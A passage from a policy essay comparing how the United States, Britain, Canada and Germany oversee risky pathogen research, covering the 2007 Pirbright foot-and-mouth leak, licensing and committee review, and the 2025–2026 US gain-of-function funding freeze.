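Undark repeated Hammond's experiment in late 2021 with eight institutions in the New York area, and after six weeks none had sent any minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. On 28 March 2025, NIH announced that institutions must post the minutes of every committee meeting held from 1 June that year on a public website. Researchers no longer have to request these minutes, and could use them to count refusals, conditions and skipped meetings across the country, as GAO did in 1987, without relying on the chairs' memories.

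Posted minutes can still be uninformative. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its guidelines with a new biosafety policy that would require a standard template for minutes. According to NIH's table of changes, institutions would also have to post accident reports, including reports of minor accidents that they need not send to NIH. At present the public can get incident reports only through a freedom of information request. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by a research-training company, also mentions a proposed centre to analyse the incident data. That would partly provide the national accident record that Ritterson and Casagrande wanted in 2017.

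The draft's biggest change would add toxins and natural disease-causing microbes to the engineered material that the committees must review now. The rules would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even if someone else pays for the project. This would not have added any oversight of the Boston study, because the university's committee already reviewed it and the draft's main provisions would not have required the university to consult NIH first.

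To make room for the extra work, the draft would let one member or a small group approve some lower-risk experiments for the whole committee, which NIH now forbids. This would allow some of what the old surveys counted as violations. The trade-off seems sensible if the full committee spends the time it saves on riskier proposals, though these lower-risk experiments include work with unmodified risk group 2 organisms, which can make people ill.

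Institutions would also have to give NIH a written assurance that they will comply, which NIH would have to approve every four years. GAO's fake company obtained an HHS assurance without human contact, so the value of this requirement will depend on whether anyone at NIH checks what institutions send.

NIH received more than 200 comments before it wrote the draft. The University of Chicago's committee supported covering unmodified organisms and suggested including microbes altered with chemicals or radiation (NIH, 2026). Campus safety staff were more worried about capacity. Some told NIH at a meeting that small institutions already struggle to staff their committees and would find a wider scope harder to manage (*CSHEMA Summary*, NIH, 2026). One suggestion was to set aside a percentage of grant money for biosafety, which would address the problem that Gillum and Vogel describe. Without a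 measure like this, the draft could produce more committees of the kind Hammond found.

The draft would leave the main penalty unchanged, so it still would not bind institutions without NIH money. NIH asked the public how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily, and comments closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a set of slides from February, scheduled the final policy for the autumn, but NIH does not appear to have published one by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication.

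## Britain after the 2007 Pirbright leak: taking regulation away from the laboratory's customer

American oversight mostly leaves the power to refuse research to the institution doing it or the agency funding it. Britain regulated its animal-disease laboratories in much the same way until August 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright, in Surrey, and infected cattle nearby. The government then moved inspection to a body that neither paid for the research nor used it.

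The laboratories at Pirbright used the escaped strain of foot-and-mouth virus for ordinary experiments and vaccine production, not gain-of-function research. The disease affects cattle, pigs and sheep, and rarely people, but the virus spreads very easily. An epidemic in 2001, which did not start in a laboratory, cost Britain about £8 billion.

### A leaking drain

Two main organisations at Pirbright worked with the strain. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research institute that also diagnosed outbreaks, handled small amounts. Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, grew two batches of 6,000 litres each in July 2007. The government asked Brian Spratt, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, to review safety at the site. It asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to investigate possible breaches.

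Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, found that the virus most likely escaped through the drains. Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid, then sent it through pipes shared with the institute to a final treatment plant. Nobody had tested how well the acid worked on the sludge of broken cells left over from each batch. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus in the sludge, a billion infectious units would have entered the pipe.

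The site's rules allowed for this by treating the pipe as part of its highest level of containment, but it leaked. HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) lists cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. Heavy rain in July may have helped the virus get out, and HSE concluded that construction vehicles probably carried contaminated soil along the road past the first infected farm.

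Some of this account is inferred. The investigators had no direct evidence of virus in the soil, and genetic sequencing could not show whose virus had escaped, because the outbreak strain differed from Merial's at five positions and from the institute's at six. But they found no fault in the air filters that could explain the outbreak, and the wind usually blew away from the farms, so the drains remain by far the best explanation.

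In *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, a review of the government's response, Anderson (2008) counted eight infected premises and 2,160 slaughtered animals. The outbreak cost the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) about £47 million and the livestock industry about £100 million. Bans on moving animals also hurt sheep farmers in Scotland and Wales, far from the leak.

### Who should have mended it

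People at Pirbright had worried about the pipes for years. According to Spratt, the institute, Merial, Defra and the research council that owned the site had been exchanging letters about replacing them since 2003. The council leased the site to the institute, which sublet part of it to Merial. The talks stalled over the cost, the specification, how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for, and plans to rebuild the whole site, and nobody provided the money.

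The two organisations also failed to share basic information. Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the pipe, but the institute's biosafety officer did not know this. The site director was also Merial's lead biosafety officer, so the same person was responsible for both production and safety.

In 2004 Defra told Merial that the treated liquid might still contain virus and had to be contained until the final plant had sterilised it. The Defra inspector told Anderson's team that he had relied on that plant to kill the virus. Nobody formally raised the risk with senior managers, and Anderson reports that the department had accepted it as a "tacit risk".

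### Regulator, funder and customer

Defra licensed and inspected both organisations. It also paid for much of the institute's work and depended on it to diagnose outbreaks. Spratt put Defra's share of the work at about 65%, while by Anderson's figures Defra provided 43% of the Pirbright laboratory's budget for 2007–08. Defra's chief veterinary officer sat on the institute's governing body, though in a personal capacity.

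The government asked Sir Bill Callaghan to review the arrangement. In *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, Callaghan (2007) argued that Defra could not guarantee independent decisions because it had a "compelling interest" in keeping the institute open, whatever problems its inspectors found. He did not doubt the officials' integrity. For example, Defra could have insisted as regulator that the drains be repaired, but as a funder it was also involved in the dispute over who would pay.

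Defra's lack of expertise was at least as serious as the conflict of interest. When Merial asked Defra in 2004 for its views on plans to replace part of the drains, an official replied that commenting on the specification was "outwith my competence". One senior vet inspected all the English laboratories that handled the most dangerous animal diseases, and told Callaghan's team that the work had lacked resources for years. By contrast, HSE's biological agents unit had 15 trained specialist inspectors.

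HSE spent much more than Defra in total, but not much more per laboratory. Defra spent about £100,000 a year regulating 37 licensed laboratories in England, or £2,700 each. HSE's unit cost about £1.5 million and covered 425 facilities at the two highest containment levels. That is at most £3,600 each, since the unit also oversaw many lower-level laboratories. HSE's main advantage was probably that its team was big enough to employ specialists.

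Defra's inspectors also had few ways to enforce the rules. They could recommend withdrawing a licence, which in the institute's case would have shut down a laboratory the country relied on. Defra had concerns about the institute but responded by issuing shorter licences. Local councils could prosecute, with a maximum fine of £5,000, but Callaghan knew of no prosecutions.

Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator with the right knowledge would at least have checked that the drains worked. This is plausible, but HSE, an independent regulator, was already visiting Pirbright. It oversaw staff safety and shared responsibility with Defra for the institute's work with engineered organisms. Its remit did not cover containing ordinary foot-and-mouth virus, so its independence did not help with the drains.

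### The transfer to HSE

Callaghan recommended that HSE become the single regulator for human and animal pathogens, under one set of laws and one set of containment rules. He ruled out three other candidates largely because they were Defra agencies. He wanted the system to give assurance that the risk of an accidental release was "close to zero". Laboratories would write their own risk assessments for HSE to examine, and would help pay for regulation.

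He also wanted to abolish licences for animal pathogens, because he thought they encouraged laboratories to assume the regulator had taken over responsibility for safety. Canada, by contrast, later built its system around licences.

Callaghan's review was not entirely independent. Until that September, he had chaired the commission that set HSE's enforcement policy, and one of his five colleagues on the review ran the HSE unit that stood to gain the work. Other members came from Defra, the public health service and farming. His reasons for choosing HSE are good, but the review would have been more convincing if people without a stake in the outcome had made the choice.

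HSE took over inspection and enforcement in April 2008, but Defra continued to issue the licences, according to the UK Government's response to Anderson. An official Defra assessment (2008) summarised Callaghan's view that Defra should stop acting as "regulator, licensor and inspector" while it was a major customer. Callaghan also wanted a single legal framework by the end of 2008. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* lists this among the recommendations that the government accepted, but the framework never replaced the separate rules.

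### Permission, inspection and punishment

A British laboratory therefore still deals with three sets of rules, which work broadly as they did when Callaghan described them:

- **Human pathogens:** an employer must notify HSE and receive an acknowledgement before starting work with dangerous ones.
- **Engineered organisms:** a laboratory must notify the authorities before it first works with them. For the two highest of four risk classes, it needs written consent before each activity. In England, HSE and Defra give this consent jointly.
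- **Listed animal pathogens:** nobody may possess one without a licence.

These rules apply whoever pays for the research, so a company or a privately funded university project needs the same permission as a government laboratory. They also give the regulator far more to review than the HHS panel, which received four projects. HSE processed 1,333 notifications between April 2002 and late 2007, or more than 200 a year, though these included much less dangerous work.

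HSE can consent to laboratories leaving out precautions that make no sense for the agent they are working with. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report*, from a House of Commons inquiry into laboratory safety, quotes Paul Logan of HSE on the example of prions, the infectious proteins behind diseases such as BSE, which do not need some of the precautions used against airborne germs. Logan thought that having to apply for such exceptions "gets people to think about what they are going to be doing".

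Once work starts, HSE can inspect it. If inspectors find a problem, they can issue an improvement notice, which requires the employer to fix it, or a prohibition notice, which stops the activity. They can also prosecute. HSE reports that in 2024/25 it completed more than 13,200 inspections, issued about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices, and completed 246 prosecutions, 96% of which ended in a conviction. These figures cover every kind of workplace, so they don't show how often HSE uses its powers on laboratories.

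### Did separation make laboratories safer?

The clearest change is that the regulator, HSE, now prosecutes laboratories itself. It prosecuted the Pirbright Institute, as the Institute for Animal Health is now called, for breaking the terms of its licence. The institute had reported the breaches itself, and no virus escaped. It pleaded guilty and was ultimately fined £22,000, more than four times the maximum for a breach in 2007. Under the old system, Defra would have had to ask a local council to prosecute a laboratory it depended on.

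HSE also acts against private companies. HSE's *Fine for companies following failures at high-containment facility*, from 2025, describes a laboratory on an industrial estate, near a gym and a bakery, that handled high-hazard pathogens without notifying the regulator. Lab 21 Healthcare, one of the two companies involved, knew it was not complying with the law but carried on for about seven months before telling HSE. The companies were fined £52,000 and £35,000, small sums compared with the £147 million that the Pirbright outbreak cost Defra and farmers. Losing permission to work, however, can hurt a company much more than a fine.

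Merial stopped using live virus in August 2007 and got permission to restart on 6 November. Two weeks later, a faulty valve released foot-and-mouth virus into the drains again. This time the drains held, because the government had made repairs a condition of the new licence. Those repairs prevented a possible second outbreak months before HSE took over. But the institute said nobody had told it Merial was back in production, even though the licence required an agreement on sharing such information. Defra suspended the licence until February 2008.

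Merial's plant was idle for about six months altogether. The plant also made vaccine against bluetongue, a disease of sheep and cattle that reached Britain for the first time that September. The institute could not use some of its buildings for live viruses until HSE had inspected them. These delays were justified, but they show that stricter containment can slow work against disease.

Accident figures are not enough to establish whether laboratories have become safer since the transfer. HSE figures obtained by the *Telegraph* and relayed by TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet, list 286 laboratory incidents or near misses from 2010 to 2019 and 156 from January 2020, a rise from about 29 a year to 42. The rise might reflect worse safety, more laboratory work during the pandemic, or more honest reporting. A long period without an outbreak would not prove much either. The last outbreak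 blamed on Pirbright before 2007 was in 1960, and Defra did not inspect the site any better in the years between.

Many of the incidents are minor. NIBSC, a government laboratory that checks the quality of biological medicines, published HSE's response to each of its incidents. When somebody dropped a tuberculosis culture outside a safety cabinet in 2016, HSE took no further action. After a power cut in 2015, which did not breach containment, HSE sent an enforcement letter about the laboratory's safety equipment. The letter was a sensible use of a near miss. British law requires laboratories to report such events, which gives HSE information that American officials lack.

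The public sees much less of it. The Information Commissioner's *Decision notice* (2023) found that HSE had broken freedom of information law by failing to answer a request about incidents at level 4 laboratories within 20 working days. The *Telegraph* got its figures only after the commissioner had threatened HSE with contempt proceedings. HSE withheld some details because the organisms were on a list of potential terrorist weapons. That is a fair reason to withhold a laboratory's location, but a poor one for withholding the total number of incidents. Baker's *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter* reports that HSE fully answered 24% of information requests on all subjects in the second quarter of 2025, down from 49% three years earlier.

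### What the inspectors don't see

HSE still depends on laboratories to tell it what they are doing. In December 2025 its inspectors visited a government-sponsored institute in Northern Ireland to decide whether its animal-pathogen licence should continue. According to HSE (2026), they learned during the visit that staff were testing samples for bluetongue in level 2 laboratories, and added those rooms to the inspection. In Northern Ireland, HSE reports its findings to the agriculture department, which also sponsors the institute, so the old overlap between regulator and sponsor survives.

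Sometimes the laboratory itself does not know which samples are dangerous. HSE's *Risk of exposure of laboratory staff to biological agents* (2024) warned that staff could not tell which specimens needed extra precautions because information was missing from request forms. Similarly, in the CDC accidents of 2014, people handled dangerous samples that they thought were safe. A system of permissions cannot prevent such mistakes, because people do not apply for permission to take risks they do not know about.

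The system is also much better at preventing accidents than misuse. Callaghan defined biosecurity as preventing "inadvertent exposure", and his review left out the 2001 anti-terrorism law, which requires laboratories to store and use listed pathogens securely. Spratt had found reasons to worry about theft. About 120 people at the institute had access to the virus, working stocks sat in freezers in a corridor, and neither the institute nor Merial checked new staff's backgrounds much more thoroughly than an ordinary laboratory would. He found no sign that anyone had released the virus deliberately, but thought a determined worker could take some.

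HSE examines risk assessments of the harm the organism itself could do to people and the environment, and the anti-terrorism law covers who can get hold of it. Neither requires anyone to consider whether the results would help an attacker or whether the knowledge is worth the risk. A British team that wanted to alter bird flu genes as the 2011 researchers did would probably need written consent, whoever funded the work, but a well-run laboratory could expect to get it.

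## Canada and Germany: a legal licence and a voluntary committee

Canada, like Britain, gives a regulator legal power over work with dangerous organisms, whoever funds it. Germany also has binding laboratory safety rules, but to address the risk that someone could misuse the results, it relies mainly on committees of academics whose advice scientists may ignore.

### A licence for anyone who keeps a pathogen

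Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) prohibits anyone from knowingly possessing, using, making, storing or disposing of a dangerous human pathogen without a licence from the health minister. The requirement took full effect in December 2015 and applies to universities, hospitals, companies, government laboratories and people experimenting at home.

The law covers every human pathogen in risk groups 2 to 4, whether or not it is listed. Working with a hospital bacterium that the US select agent rules leave out would therefore probably require a licence in Canada. The minister keeps a public registry of pathogens and can update it without parliament's approval. The government can also ban all work with an organism, and anyone who knowingly breaks a ban faces up to 14 years in prison and a fine of C$5 million.

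The minister may issue a licence only if the work poses "no undue risk" to the public, and must give written reasons for a refusal. If the minister changes, suspends or revokes a licence, the holder can ask for a review by three experts. The minister chooses one, the holder chooses another, and those two choose the chair. The minister must consider their report but makes the final decision.

The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the system day to day. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,052 active licences, half of them in private industry and two held by amateur biologists. According to the agency's *Licensing program*, licences for more dangerous organisms are shorter and involve more frequent inspections.

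| Risk group | Example | Licences in 2024 | Longest term | Inspection policy in 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Salmonella | 975 | 5 years | 5% of licences a year |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | 71 | 3 years | At least once per licence |
| 4 | Ebola virus | 2 | 1 year | Every year |

Four more licences covered security-sensitive agents, which could be used as weapons. At the 2018–19 rate, about three in four group 2 licences would run their full five years without an inspection.

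Canadian inspectors can enter a laboratory at any reasonable time, seize material and order changes at its expense. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* (2020) reports that inspectors reviewed 78 licences that year and found 468 shortcomings under the national biosafety standard, such as poor inventories of stored pathogens. The agency issued 39 notices of non-compliance and two binding orders.

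The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Changes to Offence and Punishment Provisions* (2026) lists the current penalties. Breaking the rules with a group 2 pathogen can bring a fine of C$250,000 and six months in prison. With a more dangerous organism, the maximum is C$1 million and five years. Anyone who recklessly endangers the public by failing to take reasonable precautions faces up to ten years in prison. The law also puts a duty of care on everyone who does the work, which reduces the risk Callaghan saw that licensed laboratories would leave safety to the regulator.

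Staff who enter areas holding security-sensitive agents need a government security clearance, or an escort who has one. In March 2019, 439 people held clearances. Clearance protects against insider theft much better than the light background checks Spratt had found at Pirbright, but it is slower. Nearly half of the clearances issued that year took more than 80 working days.

### Who looks for misuse

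Applicants who plan to do research must also file a Plan for Administrative Oversight, which describes how their organisation will manage the risks of accidents and misuse. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Plan for Administrative Oversight for Pathogens and Toxins in a Research Setting* defines research to include work to create or improve a product, so companies have to file plans too. By March 2019 the agency had rated only half of the plans compliant, up from 2% two years earlier. Many laboratories were therefore probably working under licences before the agency accepted their plans.

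The laboratory also has to notice when its own research has dual-use potential. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian biosafety guideline* on the subject suggests ways to identify and reduce such risks, but laboratories may use other methods. The agency can identify some of what they miss. In 2018–19 it completed 159 risk assessments of poorly understood or possibly modified pathogens. These assessments determine an organism's risk group and whether the law covers it, but not whether a study's results would help an attacker.

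Canada has begun to regulate information as well as organisms. Amendments passed in March 2026 make it a crime to knowingly pass "sensitive information" to a foreign entity or terrorist group without lawful authority, punishable by up to life in prison. The offence cannot take effect until regulations define sensitive information. If the definition is broad, Canadian scientists could face the question Fouchier did in 2012, of whether they need government permission to submit a paper to a foreign journal.

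The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) will also require people applying to work with the most dangerous agents to disclose foreign funding, but this provision is not yet in force either. The source of funding does not determine whether a project needs a licence, but it may soon affect how closely officials examine the project.

### What the Canadian figures can and cannot tell

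Licence holders must report accidents without delay. Prosecutors cannot use these reports against them unless they lied or showed reckless disregard for other people's safety. This is close to the no-fault reporting that Ritterson and Casagrande wanted for the United States. In 2024, laboratories sent in 185 reports of all kinds. Tran and colleagues confirmed 71 incidents that exposed 132 people to a pathogen or toxin, and one resulting infection with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

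Canada had 14 confirmed infections between 2016 and 2024 over about 8,900 licence-years, or roughly 0.16% per licence per year. This rate is hardly comparable to the 0.2% per laboratory-year that Lipsitch and Inglesby took from American level 3 laboratories, because a Canadian licence can cover a whole facility and most are for less dangerous organisms. The important difference is that Canada counts both its licensed facilities and their accidents nationally, so anyone can calculate the rate.

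In 2024, government public health laboratories reported 262 exposures per 1,000 licences, while private industry reported 11.5. Companies may be safer, handle fewer live cultures, or report less. The government evidently suspected underreporting, because the 2026 amendments lowered the reporting threshold to prevent it.

The agency processed 346 licence applications in 2018–19, including renewals, amendments and cancellations, but its results for that year do not include the number it refused. Refusing a licence is its strongest power, and the number of refusals would be the most useful figure for judging its independence.

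The agency licenses laboratories, and the Act does not require separate permission for each new study. The licence describes the facility and names the permitted activities and the organisms or their risk groups. The agency can attach conditions that reflect the nature of the work.

### The commission Germany did not set up

Germany came close to adopting a much more specific kind of control. In 2012, during the dispute over the bird flu papers, the federal government asked the German Ethics Council, which advises it and parliament, to examine biosecurity and freedom of research. In *Stellungnahme*, a statement to a parliamentary committee, Catenhusen (2015) describes the request as a reaction to research projects that had raised the issue internationally.

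The German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) called for a national code of conduct and a new commission to review dual-use research of concern. Public funders would support such research only if the commission approved it. The council also wanted a law that would define this research, establish the commission and require scientists to consult it before starting (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2014).

Silja Vöneky, who led the council's working group, told the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, that judging by American figures, the commission would probably review about ten cases a year. She argued that submitting so few experiments to an independent commission would not burden scientists disproportionately.

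Three weeks after the council published its opinion, the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, issued their own recommendations for handling "security-relevant research". They argued that a code was enough without a law behind it. According to *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), their main practical reason was that legislation can control the risks only to a limited extent, because methods change constantly and scientists can rarely predict how others will use their results.

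Some opponents accepted much of the council's reasoning. The Nationale Forschungsplattform für Zoonosen (2014), a network of researchers who study diseases that pass between animals and people, agreed that dual-use experiments needed an outside risk analysis before they began. But it largely supported the DFG and Leopoldina, and it welcomed a proposal from Germany's virology society to give the job to an existing commission instead of creating new ones. The dispute was therefore about who should control outside review as well as whether scientists needed it.

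Parliament's research committee held an expert session in November 2015, but as of late 2024 Germany still had no such law, which was the outcome the research organisations wanted. When a parliamentary group asked in 2022 about dual-use and weapons research at universities, the government pointed to existing laws, scientific freedom and the committees that the DFG and Leopoldina had promoted. The debate has since shifted towards espionage, military research and cooperation with China.

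### What the committees do

Each German university or research institute can set up its own committee for ethics in security-relevant research (KEF, from the German initials) or share one with others. Fifteen Bavarian universities, for example, have a joint committee. By September 2024 there were at least 122 of these committees or similar bodies, advising more than 300 institutions. They cover every subject, so the same committee may review work on viruses and on facial recognition.

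Germany's committees considered at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and gave wholly negative opinions on nine. The true total is probably higher, because many institutions did not answer the surveys. In the survey for 2022 and 2023, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found at least 30 cases. The committees approved at least seven without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised against two entirely. One was an energy project that the committee considered weapons work, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with their country's military.

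That survey does not identify any pathogen experiment among the outright rejections, but some committees recommended serious restrictions on biology. They asked scientists working with potentially pandemic pathogens to bring back risky results for another assessment before publication. They advised against creating variants that nobody had described before. In some cases they recommended a higher biosafety level than the state authority required. Canada's licence conditions could impose similar limits, but the law does not require the agency to consider whether a result is safe to publish.

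If a scientist disagrees, the committee cannot stop the project. It can explain its reasons, propose changes and try to involve people with more power. In one engineering case, a committee recommended that the institution's board discuss the project with the federal ministry that had authority over it. In particularly difficult cases, the Leopoldina can appoint specialists to weigh the risks and benefits. But the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina say that the researcher must decide whether to go ahead.

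Funders can make it harder to ignore a committee. The DFG asks applicants to say whether their work carries a direct risk of serious misuse and, if so, to weigh the risks against the benefits. Applicants should attach a committee's opinion if their university's rules require one. Some federal funding programmes require scientists to consult their committee where one exists, and the higher education laws of four German states require research ethics committees to be involved. The system is therefore not entirely voluntary, but the pressure comes mostly from institutions and public funding.

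### One project in two countries

Suppose a virologist wants to alter a bird flu virus to learn what would let it spread among mammals, and a private foundation has agreed to fund the work.

In Canada, the virologist needs a licensed laboratory, an oversight plan and, if the virus counts as security-sensitive, staff with clearances. If the laboratory already has a group 3 licence that covers the virus, the virologist may be able to start without asking the agency again, unless the licence conditions require it.

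That would change if the altered virus belonged in group 4, because the existing licence would not cover making it. The Act describes group 3 pathogens as unlikely to spread and group 4 pathogens as likely to spread, usually with no effective treatment. But the experiment is meant to find out whether the altered virus can spread, so the agency would have to classify it before anyone knew. The preamble to the Act says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protective measures, so the agency would have grounds to demand a group 4 licence from the start, which only two facilities had in 2024.

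In Germany, the virologist would have to comply with the laws on laboratory safety and genetic engineering, which also apply to private companies. A university virologist should then consult the local committee about misuse. Its members could ask whether the knowledge was worth the danger, whether a safer experiment would do, and what the paper should leave out. They might advise against the whole project. If the virologist went ahead, the DFG could not withhold funding, because the foundation was paying instead. Stopping the project would then depend on whether the university's leaders were willing to intervene.

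Moving the project to a company would change little in Canada, but in Germany the company might have no committee to consult, since the network mainly serves academic institutions.

The Canadian agency could stop the project but might not consider whether the findings were too dangerous. The German committee would consider that question, but it has no power to stop the project. Adding a project-by-project misuse review to Canada's licence would probably be easier than giving Germany's committees a veto, because Canada already has the inspectors, the penalties and a legal test that mentions security. Germany would need a new law, which the research organisations have already resisted once.

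### Does freedom of research rule out a veto?

The German position starts from the constitution, which protects freedom of research. The state may restrict that freedom to protect other constitutional goods, such as life and health, but only proportionately. The DFG and Leopoldina add that refusing research can do harm by delaying vaccines or treatments. They fear that heavy review would slow many harmless projects to catch very few dangerous ones.

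This argument gives good reason to keep a veto narrow but little reason to reject one altogether. The constitution also protects life and health, which a pandemic threatens, and German law already requires scientists to meet binding safety rules. The council proposed reviewing perhaps ten experiments a year, one at a time, which is a much smaller restriction than the American funding pause of 2014.

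The practical argument for voluntary committees is better. Scientists may talk more openly to colleagues who advise them than to officials who can stop their work, and a committee can discuss a danger that no legal definition anticipated. Canada's law can keep up with new organisms because it covers unlisted ones and lets the minister update the registry. But classifying an organism is much easier than defining in advance which ideas would help an attacker.

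However, a committee without a veto depends on the goodwill of the scientist it is advising. Nine of the 124 opinions from German committees were negative, so the committees are willing to say no. But most of the cases presumably came from scientists who were prepared to ask for advice, so the figures don't show that the system works on unwilling ones. They also don't show how many of the nine projects went ahead. The scientists most confident that their work is safe, some of them wrongly, are probably the least likely to consult anyone.

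Goodwill also doesn't help if scientists don't know the committee exists. In the latest of the surveys, the institutions' contact people estimated their committee's visibility at under 50% on average, and a quarter of them put it below 30%. A veto would not make the committees better known, so the most valuable part of the Ethics Council's proposal may have been the legal duty to consult the commission before starting research. The proposed veto also had a gap, because it worked through public funding. A privately funded scientist would have had to ask the commission for its opinion, but apparently could still have gone ahead even if the commission objected.

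## The United States in 2025 and 2026: a funding ban and a new review body

The United States suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research before it had anyone to judge individual projects. President Trump ordered the suspension in Executive Order 14292, which he signed on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy on dual-use research was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, with funding suspended in the meantime. The replacement took more than 14 months.

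### A halt with nobody to review it

Within two days of the order, NIH issued a notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), on 7 May that stopped applications for DGOF research and set out the order's definition. The term covered work that makes an infectious agent or toxin better at causing disease or spreading, that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes (such as resistance to a useful drug), and that could have "significant societal consequences".

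NIH also withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The government had halted the work it considered most dangerous but left the rules for other dual-use research uncertain.

On 18 June NIH announced in another *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would end funding for DGOF research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend funding for all other DGOF research and accept no requests for exceptions. Grant-holders had 12 days to check their own projects and report any that NIH had missed.

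### The dispute over the list

NIH was also reviewing its own grants. The director's office asked the infectious disease institute, NIAID, for a list of projects that might fall under the definition. Staff compiled one, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that NIH could pause everything on it.

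NIH defended this in a post on X, which the medical news site OncoDaily reprinted (*The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*). The agency said staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects were dangerous, and Memoli had corrected them so that NIH would comply with the order. It said a final decision on each project would come under the new White House policy.

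Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted more than 40 suspended awards. At least 22 of them were for research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 because of drug resistance. The group also cited press reports that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe, and that he had listed another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House.

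NIH and its critics agreed that staff had cleared some projects and that Memoli had overruled them, but disagreed about whether staff should have been making that judgement.

NIH had a reasonable argument. NIAID's staff had twice decided that EcoHealth Alliance's grants did not need outside review, and nobody outside could correct them. The same thing can happen again if a funder's staff can remove projects from a list before anyone else sees it. But the full list should have gone to a reviewer, and in 2025 there was none. Listing a harmless project does little harm if a panel clears it within weeks, but a great deal if the work stops for more than a year.

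NIH also stopped more than it had announced. Its June notice applied to projects "meeting the definition", but Memoli wanted a list of projects that might meet it.

Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some were trying to weaken the bacterium. On 29 July 2025 the microbiologists' society ASM wrote to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, on behalf of 40 organisations, including Treatment Action Group. ASM (2025) said NIH had stopped experiments that had been standard and safe in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years. It also complained that agencies and their staff disagreed about what the order meant.

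Both groups pointed out that the projects had already passed peer review and biosafety checks. That is a weak defence by itself, because the bird flu experiments of 2011 had passed those checks too. The better argument is that drug-resistant tuberculosis already infects people around the world, so a laboratory strain with a resistance that doctors already see in patients would add little to the danger. Someone could have made that judgement project by project, which is roughly what the NIAID staff had tried to do.

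### Seven outcomes and one test

The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. It replaced the 2024 policy and its predecessors, including the guidance behind the HHS panel. Under the U.S. Government policy, federal agencies may not pay for work on a biological agent that aims at any of the outcomes below, brings one about or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the work could also have significant negative societal consequences:

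1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules)
2. weakening the body's immune response to it, or a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to a useful drug or other treatment, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable or better at spreading
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
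6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Most of these resemble the experiments that the National Research Council singled out in 2004. The list is slightly wider than the executive order's, which covered susceptibility only in people. The order also applied only to research that made an agent better at causing disease or spreading, a condition the new definition drops.

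Much useful biology fits the list. For example, adapting a human virus to infect mice, so that scientists can test a drug on them, changes which species the virus can infect. Whether the government bans an experiment therefore depends mostly on the consequences test.

The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and disrupts the health system. Another is the loss of trade in an important farm product, so the test would probably cover work that made foot-and-mouth virus more dangerous, although the virus rarely infects people. The harm can also come from information, such as results that could help an attacker.

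The policy addresses two old criticisms. The HHS framework required that harm be likely, which made research on unstudied viruses hard to refer for review. Now it is enough that the research *could* cause serious harm. The policy also replaces lists of organisms with a judgement of risk, so a dangerous experiment no longer escapes review just because its organism isn't listed.

But the new test has the opposite bias. When nobody knows what a modified microbe will do, it is hard to show that the microbe could not cause serious harm. Because the policy sets no minimum probability for such harm, a cautious reviewer could stop a study over a remote possibility.

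The definition allows reviewers to distinguish between safer and riskier studies of antibiotic resistance in tuberculosis, but does not require them to. Suppose scientists expose the bacterium to one antibiotic to find out which genes let it survive. That meets outcome 3, but if doctors already see the same resistance in patients and other drugs still work, an escape would be unlikely to overwhelm hospitals, and the study should pass. A strain that resisted every available drug would be a much harder case.

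It is also unclear whether reviewers should weigh a project's benefits when they decide whether it is DGOF. A footnote to the definition states that some research will help to develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed against" the possible harm. If reviewers do this, the ban becomes a judgement of risk against benefit, and a funder can get a dangerous project through by promising a vaccine. If they don't, the government must refuse to fund any experiment that meets the definition, however many lives it might save. The guidance for agencies will have to specify which rule applies.

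### From the scientist to the board

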